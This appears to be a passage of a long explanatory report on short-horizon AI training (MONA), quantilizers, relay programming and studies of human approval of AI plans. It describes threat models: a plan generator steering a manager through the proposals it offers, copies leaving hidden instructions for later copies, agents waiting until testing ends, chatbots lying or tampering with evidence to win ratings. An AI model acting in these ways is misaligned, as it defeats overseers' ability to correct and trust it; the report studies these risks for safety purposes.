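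The studies provide good evidence that some language models prepare a word several words in advance, and that larger models do this more. Their results differ on how common this is in small models. None of the experiments tested whether a model can secretly plan a strategy over many days, which is very different from preparing a rhyme.

The link to one-step training is looser than it first appears, because training a model to predict a later word also adjusts the computation it performs on earlier words. Preparing for later words can therefore reduce its errors. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that RL may create more pressure to plan, because the model then has to continue from its own bad choices, whereas in text training it always sees the correct previous word. They did not test this. If they are right, a shorter optimization horizon might weaken that pressure between steps, but training on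 a step that contains a whole essay or program would still reward planning within that step.

### Incentives, computation and the length of a proposal

A one-step optimization horizon limits an agent's incentives because later rewards can't reinforce an earlier action unless they affect training in some other way, such as through feedback that already includes them or selection among finished agents. The horizon doesn't limit how much the agent can compute before acting or how far ahead it can reason. If the approver rewards good long-term plans, the agent has a reason to think them through.

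Turning off search, capping its depth, and capping how much a language model can write before it acts all limit computation while the system is running. These limits can make a system weaker, but they don't change what its training rewarded or remove foresight that training has already stored. The chess program, for example, still benefits from Stockfish's earlier searches.

A cap on the length of a proposal doesn't limit how far ahead the system searches or how long a plan it can pursue. AlphaZero can run a long search and still output a single move, and a user who accepts one move after another carries out its whole plan.

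## Relay programming and the chaining of short proposals into long plans

Short pieces of work make a long plan only if they fit together. In the autumn of 2018, the research organization Ought tested how well people's short contributions fit together by having programmers work in relay. Each programmer spent ten minutes on a problem, then handed it to someone who had not seen the earlier work. Goldhaber and Evans describe the results in *Solving math problems by relay*.

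Ought was studying factored cognition, the idea that people can break a hard thinking task into small tasks and solve each one without knowing about the whole. The idea matters for AI because developers can collect many examples of what a person does in ten minutes but very few of what a person does in ten years. If the solutions to small tasks combine well, developers could build a capable system out of parts that each imitate a few minutes of human work.

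### Ten minutes each

The problems came from Project Euler, a website of puzzles that require both mathematics and programming. A simple one asks how many ways there are to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers. A player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes for a typical problem. In the relay, the players shared a document for notes and an editor for code. The first player received only the problem. The relay ended when somebody computed the right answer, which the website could check.

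The 103 volunteers started 40 problems and solved four of them in a total of 48 hours. That was 288 turns, an average of about seven turns, or 72 minutes, per problem. More than five people worked on only 25 of the problems. Many problems may therefore have gone unsolved because too few people worked on them, and the 10% success rate doesn't show how many the volunteers could have solved with more turns.

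More turns did not always help. The longest chain had 41 players, who spent nearly seven hours on a problem about numbers that contain every digit and failed to solve it. Their program recorded which digits each number had used, but one line wrongly marked the first digit as unused. The error was still there when the last player finished. Goldhaber and Evans think that it probably caused the failure, and that each player's ten minutes was too short to find it in such a complicated program.

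The notes also caused trouble. One player recalled spending a whole turn reading a ten-page document with no clear next step. The same player made the most progress when an earlier player had left a small task that didn't require understanding the rest of the problem, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. Some players began crossing out dead ends and labelling their notes so that others could skip them. On one problem, several players used their turns to tidy the document.

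On the Prize Strings problem, by contrast, players quickly built on each other's work and reached the right answer. On another problem, the relay's answer was off by only about one unit in the eighth decimal place.

Goldhaber and Evans concluded that relay is probably less efficient than working alone, at least for inexperienced players on problems like these. They had not compared the two rigorously, and they thought players might improve with practice. Goldhaber later said that he had learned little from the experiment about factored cognition in general, because he couldn't tell whether the poor results came from the problems, the teams or the software. Ought stopped the relay work and moved on to experiments in which people solved separate branches of a problem without seeing the other branches.

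### A harsher reading, and the replies

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, drew a much more pessimistic lesson in a 2022 essay he described as deliberately one-sided. A participant had told him that the shared notes were mostly useless and that people kept repeating each other's work until one player, usually the same one, ignored the notes and solved the whole problem in a single turn. Wentworth thought the published account matched this description, but it does so only in part, since the players on Prize Strings did build on earlier work.

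Wentworth argued that anyone who had worked in a company would have expected the relay to fail. In his view, most people in a bureaucracy are trying to help, but it still works badly because coordination is difficult. As an example, he said that a business owner who knows what she wants from a contract and a lawyer who knows contract law usually produce a worse contract together than a business owner who is also an expert in the law. He accepted that some work divides well, but thought an AI safety method built on dividing work would need nearly all problems to divide well.

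Rohin Shah replied that he had predicted the difficulty before anyone played. For a problem that would take one person about five hours, he had expected the relay to be more than 50 times slower, which would mean over 1,500 ten-minute turns. He had been more hopeful about 45-minute problems, though he thought one player might solve such a problem while ignoring the earlier notes. He also said AI systems might do better than people, because copies of one model could share a goal and developers could work out a good procedure once and give it to every copy. Wentworth accepted the point about procedures but said researchers should then test such procedures on people.

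They also disagreed about whether shared goals would solve the problem. Wei Dai pointed out that economists usually attribute the inefficiency of organizations to their members' conflicting interests, which identical copies would not have. Wentworth answered that he had worked at start-ups of about 20 people where everyone broadly wanted the same thing and still had plenty of trouble coordinating.

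The relay differs from short-horizon planning under human approval in two ways. Nobody had to approve a contribution before the next player built on it, so an error could pass through 41 players. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Microtasking on Programming* describes an arrangement closer to approval, in which workers take over partly finished code and review each contribution. The relay also replaced the person at every handover. An approver who stays with a project remembers its purpose and what has already failed, so she doesn't have to work them out again every ten minutes. The relay is better evidence about an organization where a different employee approves each proposal.

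### Eighty proposals and a trillion courses

Suppose an AI offers a manager four proposals in each of twenty rounds, and she picks one each time. She reads only 80 proposals, but her choices select one of 4²⁰ (about 1.1 trillion) possible sequences.

If each choice has a 95% chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance that all twenty are right is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. To have a 95% chance of getting all twenty right, she would need about a 99.7% chance of being right in each round.

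This calculation fits projects in which one bad choice spoils everything that follows. It is too pessimistic when she can correct mistakes, as with the restaurant-booking agent's wrong click.

Her mistakes may also be related. Suppose she judges 95% of projects perfectly but has a blind spot that makes her choose wrongly in every round of the other 5%. She is still right in 95% of rounds overall, and 95% of her projects now go entirely right. But each failed project contains twenty mistakes in the same direction, which is much more dangerous than one mistake and nineteen good decisions.

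Getting each choice right on its own may not be enough. Whether limiting the AI's horizon helps depends on where the long course of action comes from.

### Where the long strategy comes from

Often the person intends the long plan and does the optimizing, as when a cancer researcher consults a boxed AI over many sessions. The AI's short horizon doesn't prevent this and isn't meant to, because the researcher's foresight makes the arrangement useful. It also doesn't protect against a person with bad intentions, who can divide a harmful project into requests that each look innocent. Somebody else would have to notice how the requests fit together.

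Short proposals can also add up to a long course of action that nobody wanted. Say a clinic asks an AI each week for a small change that will reduce waiting times, and each week the AI proposes making appointments 3% shorter. The first change takes 36 seconds off a 20-minute appointment, and the manager reasonably approves it. After twenty such changes, appointments last just under 11 minutes. The manager might have rejected 11-minute appointments if the AI had proposed them in the first week.

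Each step was optimized for waiting times, without anyone considering where the steps led as a whole. A short horizon doesn't help with this kind of drift and may make it worse, since an AI trained on patients' health over the following year would have had a reason to stop. With a short-horizon AI, the manager has to consider patients' later health herself.

Steps can also work against each other. In a comment on the MONA blog post, a reader compared the agent's steps to generations in an economic model. Each generation cares only about its own welfare, but it can predict what the next will do and may try to restrict the next one's choices. Farquhar and colleagues hoped there would be little such conflict, because the approver is supposed to make the steps serve a common plan, but they thought it could happen with a bad enough approver.

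A different danger arises if the plan generator has a lasting aim of its own. It can pursue that aim by controlling which proposals the manager sees, even if she never approves a bad one. Suppose 1,024 actions are possible in each round. The generator reduces them to four, and the manager picks one. The generator has narrowed the possibilities by a factor of 256 and the manager by a factor of four, even though she makes the final decision every time. If all four proposals advance the generator's aim, any choice she makes will advance it too.

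Here the generator does the optimizing. A one-step training horizon helps because the generator is not rewarded for steering later rounds. But it might still come to aim at steering them, for example by learning a goal that differs from its reward. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of open problems about agents that are part of the world they act in, argues that a search through a large and varied enough set of possibilities will find some strategies that work against the searcher, and that such a strategy does best by waiting until testing is over. A series of harmless early rounds is therefore weak evidence that later rounds will be harmless.

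Finally, people may keep whatever worked. A charity might ask an AI for four fundraising letters each month, send them to different groups of donors, and use the one that raised the most money as the model for the next month's four. The AI plans only one letter ahead, and the staff may have no long-term plan for the letters' style. But after a year, the letters have gone through twelve rounds of selection for money raised. If false urgency raises money, the letters may become steadily more misleading, even if nobody at the charity decided to mislead donors.

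The staff's choices and the donors' responses together optimize the strategy. A short training horizon can't prevent this because the selection happens outside training. The same was true in the experiment where copying successful learners restored cooperation among agents trained on immediate reward. To prevent it, the charity would have to judge letters before sending them and stop using donations to decide which to imitate. Most organizations would find that hard to accept.

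Learning from results can also make an approver less careful. Another reader of the MONA blog post suggested that a weaker, trusted model could take advice from a stronger one and gradually learn which advice worked. Someone replied that if developers trained the weaker model to succeed at the task, it would learn to accept whatever the stronger model suggested and would no longer restrain it. Similarly, a manager whose bonus depends on results may start approving proposals on trust after enough of the ones she didn't understand have turned out to be profitable.

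Selection can favour persuasive ideas as well as successful ones. Wentworth raised this concern about systems in which many workers pass answers up a hierarchy. Each worker decides which arguments to pass on, so compelling arguments are passed on more often, whether or not they are true. With enough workers, the arguments that reach the top have been selected many times for persuasiveness, even if every worker is honest.

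### How a limit on each step weakens

The mathematics of quantilizers shows how much freedom a chain of modest steps can allow. Jessica Taylor introduced them as an alternative to AI systems that always take the highest-scoring action. A quantilizer starts with a base distribution, which gives the probability of each action under some trusted source, such as human behaviour. It ranks the actions by expected score, keeps the best ones that together make up a fraction q of the probability, and picks at random among those. If D(a) is the probability that a person takes action a, and Q(a) the probability that the quantilizer does, then

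Q(a) ≤ D(a) / q

With q at 0.1, no action becomes more than ten times as likely as under human behaviour. Suppose one in every 1,000 of a human trader's decisions is very profitable but crashes the market. A system that maximizes profit would make that decision every time, while the quantilizer would make it at most once in 100. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a summary of Taylor's work, the expected harm from such a quantilizer is at most ten times that from the human behaviour it is based on.

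*Embedded Agency* compares this to choosing from a large heap of apples in which one is rotten. A random choice is very likely safe, but a search for the most extreme apple may find the rotten one. The method suits cases where people know a safe way to behave but can't say what would make an action harmful. MIRI reports that in those cases no other strategy with the same limit on harm does better.

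The guarantee is for a single choice. If the quantilizer chooses again at every step, the factors multiply:

Q(a₁, …, aₙ) ≤ D(a₁, …, aₙ) / qⁿ

For ten steps with q at 0.1, a sequence may be up to 10¹⁰, or ten billion, times as likely as under human behaviour.

A chain can reach this limit. Suppose a harmful plan has ten steps, and at each step a person who had followed the plan so far would take the next one 10% of the time. A person would complete the plan once in ten billion attempts. If the plan's next step scores highest every time, it makes up the entire top 10%, so the quantilizer takes it with certainty. Although no single step is unusual, the quantilizer completes the plan every time.

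Limiting how unusual each step can be gives little protection if a dangerous system can be built in ten ordinary steps. MIRI suggests that a quantilizer could avoid handing its work to a more dangerous system that maximizes its score, because a person would rarely do that. But a person might often rent a server, download a model, or give a program access to an account, and building such a system may take only steps like these.

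A stricter limit on each step restores the guarantee but makes the quantilizer less useful. To keep a ten-step sequence at most ten times as likely as it would be from a human, q has to be about 0.79, so the quantilizer can discard only the worst 21% of human behaviour at each step. With twenty steps, it can discard only the worst 11%, so it acts almost like an ordinary person.

Choosing the best of several proposals has a similar effect. If the manager's four proposals are random samples of what a person might do, any particular action is at most four times as likely to appear among them as in a single sample. Over twenty rounds, her choices could make a particular sequence of actions up to 4²⁰ times as likely. This is the same 1.1 trillion as before, but here it measures how far a series of small selections can move a project from what a person would normally do.

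The multiplication also makes chaining useful. In chess, an AI could repeatedly find a short manoeuvre to a position that its user recognizes as good but would have needed luck to reach alone. A little luck every few moves would let the user play far above his own strength. Any method that allows this improvement also allows an equally large change for the worse, unless the user recognizes the harm.

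These calculations assume that the base distribution describes a trusted person. A developer would actually train a model to imitate people, and *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) shows that staying close to an imitation doesn't guarantee staying close to the person. If a person never deletes backups, a quantilizer that makes actions at most ten times as likely will never delete them either. But an imitator with limited evidence might give deletion a probability of one in 1,000. The quantilizer could then delete the backups with a probability of 1% at each step, or about 63% at least once in 100 steps. The paper suggests using an imitator that asks for help when it is uncertain. This avoids the problem in theory, but nobody can yet run that imitator in its exact form, and its designers have no way to test it.

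### Judging the accumulated course

One remedy is to apply the limit to the whole series of changes instead of to each step. The clinic's manager could compare every proposal with the original 20-minute appointment as well as with last week's schedule. She could also set a limit in advance, such as a total reduction of two minutes, which the AI would reach after the third change, at just over 18 minutes.

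Quantilizers allow the same change. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) treated a complete way of playing a game as a single "action". A quantilizer that ranks complete ways of playing and samples from the top 10% can make any of them at most ten times as likely as it was in the base distribution, however many moves it contains.

Carey tried the idea on three simulated tasks where the score differed from what the designer wanted. In a pinball game, an agent could score points by trapping the ball between two bumpers indefinitely. In another task, the score rewarded a one-legged robot for leaning forward, and an agent trained on that score leaned until it fell over. Carey collected human attempts at each task, kept those with the highest scores, and trained a neural network to imitate them.

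In all three tasks, the quantilizers did better on the designer's real goal than agents trained by ordinary RL. They did substantially better than a network that imitated all the human attempts on the robot task, when keeping the top 1% of attempts, but somewhat worse on the other two. One of those was pinball, the only task where the theory offered a guarantee. The guarantee did not strictly apply to these networks, because they learned from samples of human play and only approximated the ideal quantilizer.

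Whole-course selection also needs many complete examples. Carey had 3,835 attempts with the robot, so the top 1% contained about 38. The pinball data included 380 games, so the top 1% would be about four. A company applying the method to year-long projects would have far fewer examples. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* shows that an algorithm can choose a whole policy efficiently in a small formal model where every situation and its consequences are known, but real projects rarely have such a model.

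Reviewing the steps taken so far is more practical for a human approver than reviewing every possible plan in advance. After twenty rounds, she has one sequence to examine instead of 1.1 trillion. That sequence still contains 190 pairs of steps that might work together, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the sequence's length. In the MONA discussion, one contributor suggested that AI debaters could point the approver to the parts of a long record that matter for the current choice. He also suggested that she rate a step she couldn't follow, even a correct one, lower than several smaller steps that reached the same conclusion.

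Farquhar and colleagues expect the approver to see the history of the task, which is compatible with MONA as long as she uses it only to judge the next step. If she later rewards the early steps because the project turned out well, she restores the incentive that MONA removes. An organization could avoid this by letting reviewers stop or redirect a project without feeding their verdict on the whole project back into training.

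### Steps that people can undo

Drift is less serious if people can reverse it. The clinic can restore 20-minute appointments in a day, but it can't immediately replace doctors who resigned because of the shorter ones. A rule that allows only reversible steps therefore requires someone to foresee consequences that may appear much later.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) makes this requirement precise for agents that predict the results of their actions. An action is irrecoverable if it leads to an unsafe situation whatever the agent does afterwards. The proof assumes that the unsafe situation occurs within H steps, with at least some minimum probability. An agent that looks H steps ahead can predict it, and a large enough penalty for unsafe situations makes every irrecoverable action score worse than a safe one. For example, if a car travelling too fast on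 ice will crash within five seconds, the agent driving it has to look five seconds ahead.

How far ahead the check needs to look depends on how long the harm takes to appear, which may be much longer than the proposal lasts. A one-day change to a clinic's schedule could need a check that covers a year. Either the person who approves the change or a separate model can do that check, so the generator can keep its short horizon. But the check fails if its horizon is too short, however cautious the generator is.

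Undoing steps can also reintroduce selection by results. A reader of the MONA blog post suggested letting the approver watch what an action does and reverse it if the result looks bad. This would catch many ordinary mistakes. But if people try ten proposals at every step, reverse nine and keep the one with the best measured result, they are searching for successful outcomes by hand, and they would keep a proposal that scored best by corrupting the measurement. The charity could avoid this by deciding beforehand which harms justify withdrawing a letter, and by not rewriting the letter repeatedly until it raises more money.

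### Forgetting between proposals

A developer can also start a fresh copy of the generator for every proposal, with no private memory of earlier ones. Each copy could then continue a twenty-round plan only by working out the plan's current stage from the same record that the approver can read. This makes it harder to carry out a hidden plan that depends on remembering earlier steps.

The relay's players also started fresh and depended on what others had written down, and they spent much of their time catching up. An AI can read a ten-page document in seconds, so it would lose less time than a person, but it would still lose whatever the previous copy knew and didn't record. Fuller notes would help, though perhaps not always. Goldhaber described a study in which people took turns improving a tool and could pass on only limited information. Explaining a theory of how the tool worked could make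 the next person do worse, which the researchers suspected was because the theory discouraged experimentation.

An approver can miss some of what readable notes convey, as the hidden use of nationality in the MONA loan experiment showed. A limit on memory therefore works better when combined with a short optimization horizon, which removes the training reward for hiding messages in the notes.

The work itself can also serve as memory. A generator could leave an instruction in a program or filing system for a later copy to find, and the 41 relay players who missed one faulty line show how easily such an instruction could survive unnoticed. Even without a message, copies of the same model may share an aim and respond to the same situation in the same way. Erasing their memory would then hide their past decisions from them without changing that aim.

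## How well people judge the plans and steps that AI proposes

When an AI plans only a short way ahead and has no memory, the person approving its proposals has to work out where each one leads, and has to be paying attention when it arrives. Psychologists have measured how far ahead people plan, and AI companies have begun to publish data on how carefully people review what they approve.

### How many moves ahead people plan

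Van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023), in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, studied a game that rewards planning but is simple enough to model. Two players take turns placing pieces on a four-by-nine board, and the first to get four in a row wins. The game has about 12 quadrillion unfinished positions.

Nobody can directly observe how many moves a player considers, so the team wrote a program that chooses moves roughly as they thought people do. It scores a position by counting patterns of pieces, explores the most promising continuations first, drops the weak ones and sometimes overlooks a pattern. The team then adjusted the program's settings to match each player. For 40 players, the program predicted about 41% of the moves held back for testing, far more than chance. In a separate experiment, its search tended to cover the squares that people looked at.

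In this study, planning depth is the length of the best line of play the program has found. The settings that fitted people best gave a depth of four to six moves. Depth counts both players' moves, so a depth of five covers three of the player's own moves and two replies.

That estimate is higher than some earlier studies found and higher than the players themselves reported. Van Opheusden and colleagues explain that the program plans the first few moves concretely and later ones more loosely. When they let the program stop searching once its choice was unlikely to change, the estimates fell. *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving*, a study of people collecting gems on a grid, notes that planning depth has no unique definition. It measures depth as the number of gems a person considers collecting in the current plan.

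It is more certain that practice increases planning depth than exactly what that depth is. Thirty people played five sessions, and their planning depth rose by about a quarter of a move per session. Their ratings rose by 90 points, enough to score about 63% against their earlier selves. The team attributes 36 of those points to deeper planning and 46 to fewer lapses of attention. Planning depth also rose by a little under one move among 1,000 people who played at least 100 games on their phones.

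With 20 seconds per move instead of 5, players planned about 0.6 of a move further ahead but did not play measurably better. Judging by the model, they also seem to have overlooked more patterns, cancelling out the benefit.

MONA trains an agent on one step at a time, so an approver who thinks five steps ahead looks further than the agent is trained to look. Whether that is far enough depends on the size of the steps. Five clicks might not complete a booking form, while five stages of a building project could take a year. People can also judge a move by its resemblance to good moves they have seen, without working out what follows. Psychologists have long disputed how much of expertise comes from recognizing such patterns and how much from looking ahead. *Searching for answers* (Gobet and Waters, 2023) treats the four-in-a-row study as a contribution to that debate. Van Opheusden and colleagues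 found evidence of both. Stronger players remembered the important patterns better, which may have let them evaluate more positions in the same time.

Unlike many approvers, the players knew the rules, chose their own moves and learned within minutes whether they had won. An approver may be judging someone else's idea in an unfamiliar field, and may not learn for a year whether it was any good. Such an approver may be more like the people in *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, which contrasts an "intuitive gamer" with an expert model that searches about five moves deep.

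### Approving a plan before it runs

In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) had 248 people use an AI assistant for six everyday tasks. The assistant, which ran on the now-old GPT-3.5-turbo, wrote a numbered plan and then carried it out in a simulation, turning each main step into one action.

About half the participants could edit the plan before it ran. About half could check each action and approve it, ask for a different one or specify their own. Some participants could do both, and some could do neither.

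Three of the six plans were flawed from the start. The plan for exchanging currency, for example, put two transactions into one step. The assistant could take only one action per step, so it left out one of the transactions.

Every participant said whether they trusted the plan to produce the right result. Among those who could not edit the plans, about 87% trusted the sound plans and about the same share trusted the flawed ones (averages of the published figures). Their trust therefore hardly depended on whether a plan was sound. Letting people edit the plans did not make their trust more accurate.

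This way of scoring trust is a little harsh. It counts trust in the credit-card plan as a mistake because the plan had a fault, but the assistant completed that task correctly 78% of the time without help. Trust in the currency plan was more clearly misplaced. At least 80% of the people who couldn't edit that plan trusted it, though it never worked without edits.

The table shows how often each group ended with the right result.

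| Task | Initial plan | No involvement | Edited plan only | Checked actions only | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | flawed | 0% | 10% | 0% | 13% |
| Pay credit card | flawed | 78% | 66% | 72% | 75% |
| Book TV repair | flawed | 44% | 36% | 42% | 52% |
| Set alarms | sound | 95% | 75% | 89% | 82% |
| Book flights | sound | 98% | 92% | 91% | 90% |
| Plan a trip | sound | 6% | 3% | 23% | 22% |
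| Average | | 54% | 47% | 53% | 56% |

Editing fixed a few of the currency plans, but it also damaged plans that had been fine. Checking actions helped most with the trip, where the plan was sound but the assistant usually picked an itinerary that didn't match the request. On average, people who edited plans and checked actions were right only slightly more often than people who did neither, and the difference was not statistically significant. Being involved also made the work more demanding and left people less confident. One participant wrote of the planning stage, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)."

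Experience with similar assistants didn't help either. People who reported more experience trusted the assistant more and were slightly worse at telling its correct results from its incorrect ones. The board-game players improved with practice, but they could learn from finding out whether they had won.

A current model would probably make fewer mistakes on these tasks, so the accuracy figures are dated. The finding about trust may hold for longer, because newer models also write plans that look orderly and complete. However, the participants had little at stake, since they were handling imaginary money and earned a bonus of five pence for each sound plan and each correct result.

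### Approving step by step, day after day

People who use an AI agent for months may develop different habits. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses how people supervise Claude Code, the company's coding agent. At the time, Claude Code asked for permission before each action unless the user changed the settings.

New users let the AI run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it for 750 sessions did so in over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work between the user's messages), compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions.

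Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise rather than a loss of interest. People who approve every action rarely need to interrupt, while those who let the agent run have to step in when it goes wrong. That is plausible, but the interruption rate doesn't measure how many problems people missed. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or a correction. Another 17% of interruptions were because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

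People were also less involved in harder tasks. In data from Anthropic's other customers, they were involved in some way in 87% of an agent's actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. Anthropic suggests that approving each action becomes impractical as the number of actions grows. If so, short-horizon proposals would get the least approval on long tasks, where they need it most.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) gives less reassuring figures. Users approved 97% of requests for permission. Most of those requests were probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that people were careless. To test whether they were, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replace one request in each session with a plainly dangerous command. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

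Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. They caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after seeing 50 or more requests.

Anthropic used this study to justify replacing manual approval with an automated check, so it had an interest in the result. The testers also worked in a test environment, where they would not lose their own files if they made a mistake. They might have been more careful on their own computers. But the test environment doesn't easily explain the decline during a session, since it stayed the same throughout.

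People paid more attention to plans than to single actions. Claude Code can present a plan before starting work, and users rejected 39% of those plans, compared with 3% of requests to take a single action. This appears to conflict with the trust that He and colleagues found, but Claude Code's users were mostly judging plans for their own software and may have rejected many because they wanted something different. The rejection rate also doesn't measure whether they rejected the right plans.

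These figures show a trade-off in choosing the size of a step. If an agent needs 200 commands to finish a job, it could ask for approval 200 times or present five plans of 40 commands each. The user will probably read the five plans more carefully, but each contains 780 pairs of commands that might interact. If she approves the commands one at a time, she may have stopped reading by the 50th, and then even a plainly harmful one can get through. Chained approvals also allow slow drift.

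The findings apply most directly to people who approve actions while an agent is working. MONA mainly uses approval during training, where inattention has a different effect. When a Claude Code user clicks "approve" without paying attention, the command runs. An inattentive MONA rater might give everything the same score, so the agent learns little from her but isn't rewarded more for a hack than for any other action. She does more damage if she consistently gives high scores to plans that merely look good, as He's participants might have done.

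After failures of step-by-step approval in its long-running model, OpenAI added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can pause the session for the user to inspect. Its July 2026 account also describes training the model to remember its instructions better during long runs, but does not mention shortening the model's horizon.

### Rating advice before or after the result

If people are easily impressed by a good-looking plan, it might be better to show them its results before asking them to rate it. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue for this in *RLHS*, over the usual form of RLHF, where people rate a response without knowing what its results will be.

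Their example is a customer who wants a television with 8K resolution. None of the three on sale has it, but only the shop's chatbot can see the feature list. If the chatbot is honest, she buys nothing. If it falsely claims that one has 8K, she buys that one and leaves happy, though she may discover the truth at home.

Liang and colleagues score the shopper's outcome using a measure they call true utility. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying something that doesn't meet her requirement scores −1. Buying something suitable scores the price of the cheapest suitable item divided by the price she paid, so paying $500 when a $400 set would have met her requirement scores 0.8.

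Suppose the chatbot's false claim leaves her 90% sure that the cheapest set has 8K. She expects a utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8, so if she rates the answers by what she expects, she will rate the lie above the honest answer. Once she finds out that the claim was false, the lie scores −1 and the honest answer scores 0.

More generally, let s be the state of the world, such as which features each set has, and z her state of mind after the conversation. U(s, z) is the utility she can expect, given what she then decides to do. The two kinds of rating are

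before the result: the average of U(s, z) over what she believes about s, given z

after the result: the average of U(s, z) over a separate prediction of s, made without the conversation

The chatbot can influence z whether she rates it before or after seeing the result. If she rates it before, z affects both her decision and her opinion of that decision, so the chatbot can raise its rating by making her too optimistic. If she rates it after, z affects only her decision.

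Liang and colleagues simulate the results of purchases, because waiting for real customers to regret theirs would be slow and unfair to them. A second language model plays a customer who makes a choice, learns whether the item meets her requirement and then rates the conversation. They trained some chatbots with this method, Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation (RLHS), and others with ratings given before the customer learned the result. When they used the earlier ratings, the chatbot's ratings rose during training while true utility fell below zero.

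They then tested the two kinds of chatbot on 200 people, who rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5 before and after learning whether their purchase was suitable.

| | Trained on ratings before the result | Trained on ratings after a simulated result |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before the result | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after the result | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

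People could hardly tell the two chatbots apart during the conversation, but they returned far more of what the first one had sold them. A developer who relied on ratings from the conversation would have seen no reason to prefer the second chatbot, which was better.

The benefits of training with hindsight also carried over to other tasks. On a set of tests for made-up answers, the model trained with hindsight scored 0.50, compared with 0.44 for the original model and 0.43 for the one trained on earlier ratings.

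### What hindsight costs

MONA excludes most feedback of this kind because it can reward the early steps of a hack when the hack later succeeds, as Farquhar and colleagues found in their loan experiment.

The same thing could happen in the shop if the chatbot were an agent that could edit the product list. It could change a set's entry to "8K" and then sell the set. A rater who checked the purchase against the list would find no problem and reward both steps. But if the rater saw only the edit, they would wonder why a sales assistant was changing the list and would have no reason to approve it.

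Liang's chatbots couldn't do anything like this, because they could only talk and the features of each product were fixed. The experiments therefore show that hindsight helps against a false claim made in conversation, but they don't test whether it helps when an agent can tamper with the evidence of its success. MONA is meant to prevent that tampering, but not a convincing lie told in one step.

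Part of Liang's result may also come from better information rather than from waiting. The customer learned after the sale whether the television had 8K, but the answer was already in the chatbot's product list. A MONA rater with a copy of that list could mark down the false claim without waiting to see what the customer bought. This would work for any claim that somebody can check when the agent makes it. Nobody can check at that point whether a television will last ten years, so for a claim like that a developer has to choose between a rater who can be fooled and a result that an agent might be able to fake.

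Simulation makes the choice less stark. The simulated result in RLHS comes from a model that doesn't read the conversation, so the chatbot's statements can't make the forecast too optimistic. But if an agent acts as well as talks, a useful simulation has to include its actions, and may then reproduce the effects of any tampering. Liang and colleagues also say that processes with many stages may need a more elaborate simulation than theirs.

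People could still use simulated results to decide whether a plan should go ahead. He and colleagues suggest that an assistant rehearse its whole plan in a simulation, so that the user can see the outcome before deciding where to step in. This might have helped their currency customers notice the missing transaction. The rehearsal gives the user some hindsight, and it doesn't teach the agent to produce results that only look good as long as the developer doesn't use the user's decisions as a training reward.

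## What a short horizon costs in Go, graph search and conversation

An approver who judges a plan before seeing its results can approve a bad one or reject a good one. A well-known example of a good idea that looked bad comes from Go. In 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players. Experts at first thought AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game was a blunder, but after the game they understood that it was brilliant.

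An approver would probably have rated Move 37 poorly when AlphaGo played it. Farquhar and colleagues say such a move would be "difficult, if not impossible" to achieve with MONA, because the foresight behind it surprised people. AlphaGo could learn to play this way because its training used the results of games.

Rejecting the move would not have made anything safer in Go, where the rules settle who has won. In most other work, a baffling proposal might be a discovery or a bad idea that happens to earn a high reward, and people often can't tell which. If every baffling proposal is one or the other, and a discovery gains 10 points while a disguised hack loses 100, an approver does better on average by rejecting them all unless more than about 91% are discoveries. In Go, none are disguised hacks, so she always loses by refusing, but in business or research nobody knows the share.

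One famous move doesn't show how large the loss would be over many games. AlphaGo might have won that game with an ordinary move.

### Teaching the approver first

If an approver rejects good moves because she doesn't understand them, a developer could try to teach her the ideas behind them. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried this with chess in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025). AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, reached superhuman strength by playing against itself. The team suspected that it had learned ideas no human player had, which they call machine-unique knowledge, and they give Move 37 as an example.

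Researchers searched AlphaZero's internal activity for concepts, without deciding beforehand what to look for, and kept those that were new to human chess and teachable. Four grandmasters then tried to solve puzzles that illustrated the concepts, studied AlphaZero's choices in those puzzles, and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. The players did better after the lessons, although the lessons failed to teach at least one concept.

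A grandmaster who has learned such an idea could approve a move she would once have rejected. Farquhar and colleagues compare the strategies that experts understand to the area under a spotlight. MONA keeps the agent inside that area, and lessons like these would widen it.

But the lessons came from a system that had learned from the results of whole games. To copy the method elsewhere, a developer would first have to train an agent with ordinary RL, which MONA is meant to avoid. Such training does no harm in chess and might be acceptable in a well-sealed simulation.

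The lessons can also be no better than the score the teacher learned from. A concept that helps AlphaZero win is a sound chess concept, but in the box-pushing puzzle, an agent trained on the faulty reward would have learned that a box in front of the camera is a promising position. An approver taught by that agent might start approving the first half of the hack. We also can't infer much about how much an ordinary approver could learn about an unfamiliar subject from four of the best chess players in the world, who were studying a game they had played since childhood.

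### Following links one at a time

Go shows that a short horizon hurts performance, but we can't measure by how much because nobody can rerun AlphaGo's games with a shorter horizon. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled comparison in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*. They gave the same language model the same questions and changed only how far it looked ahead before choosing a step.

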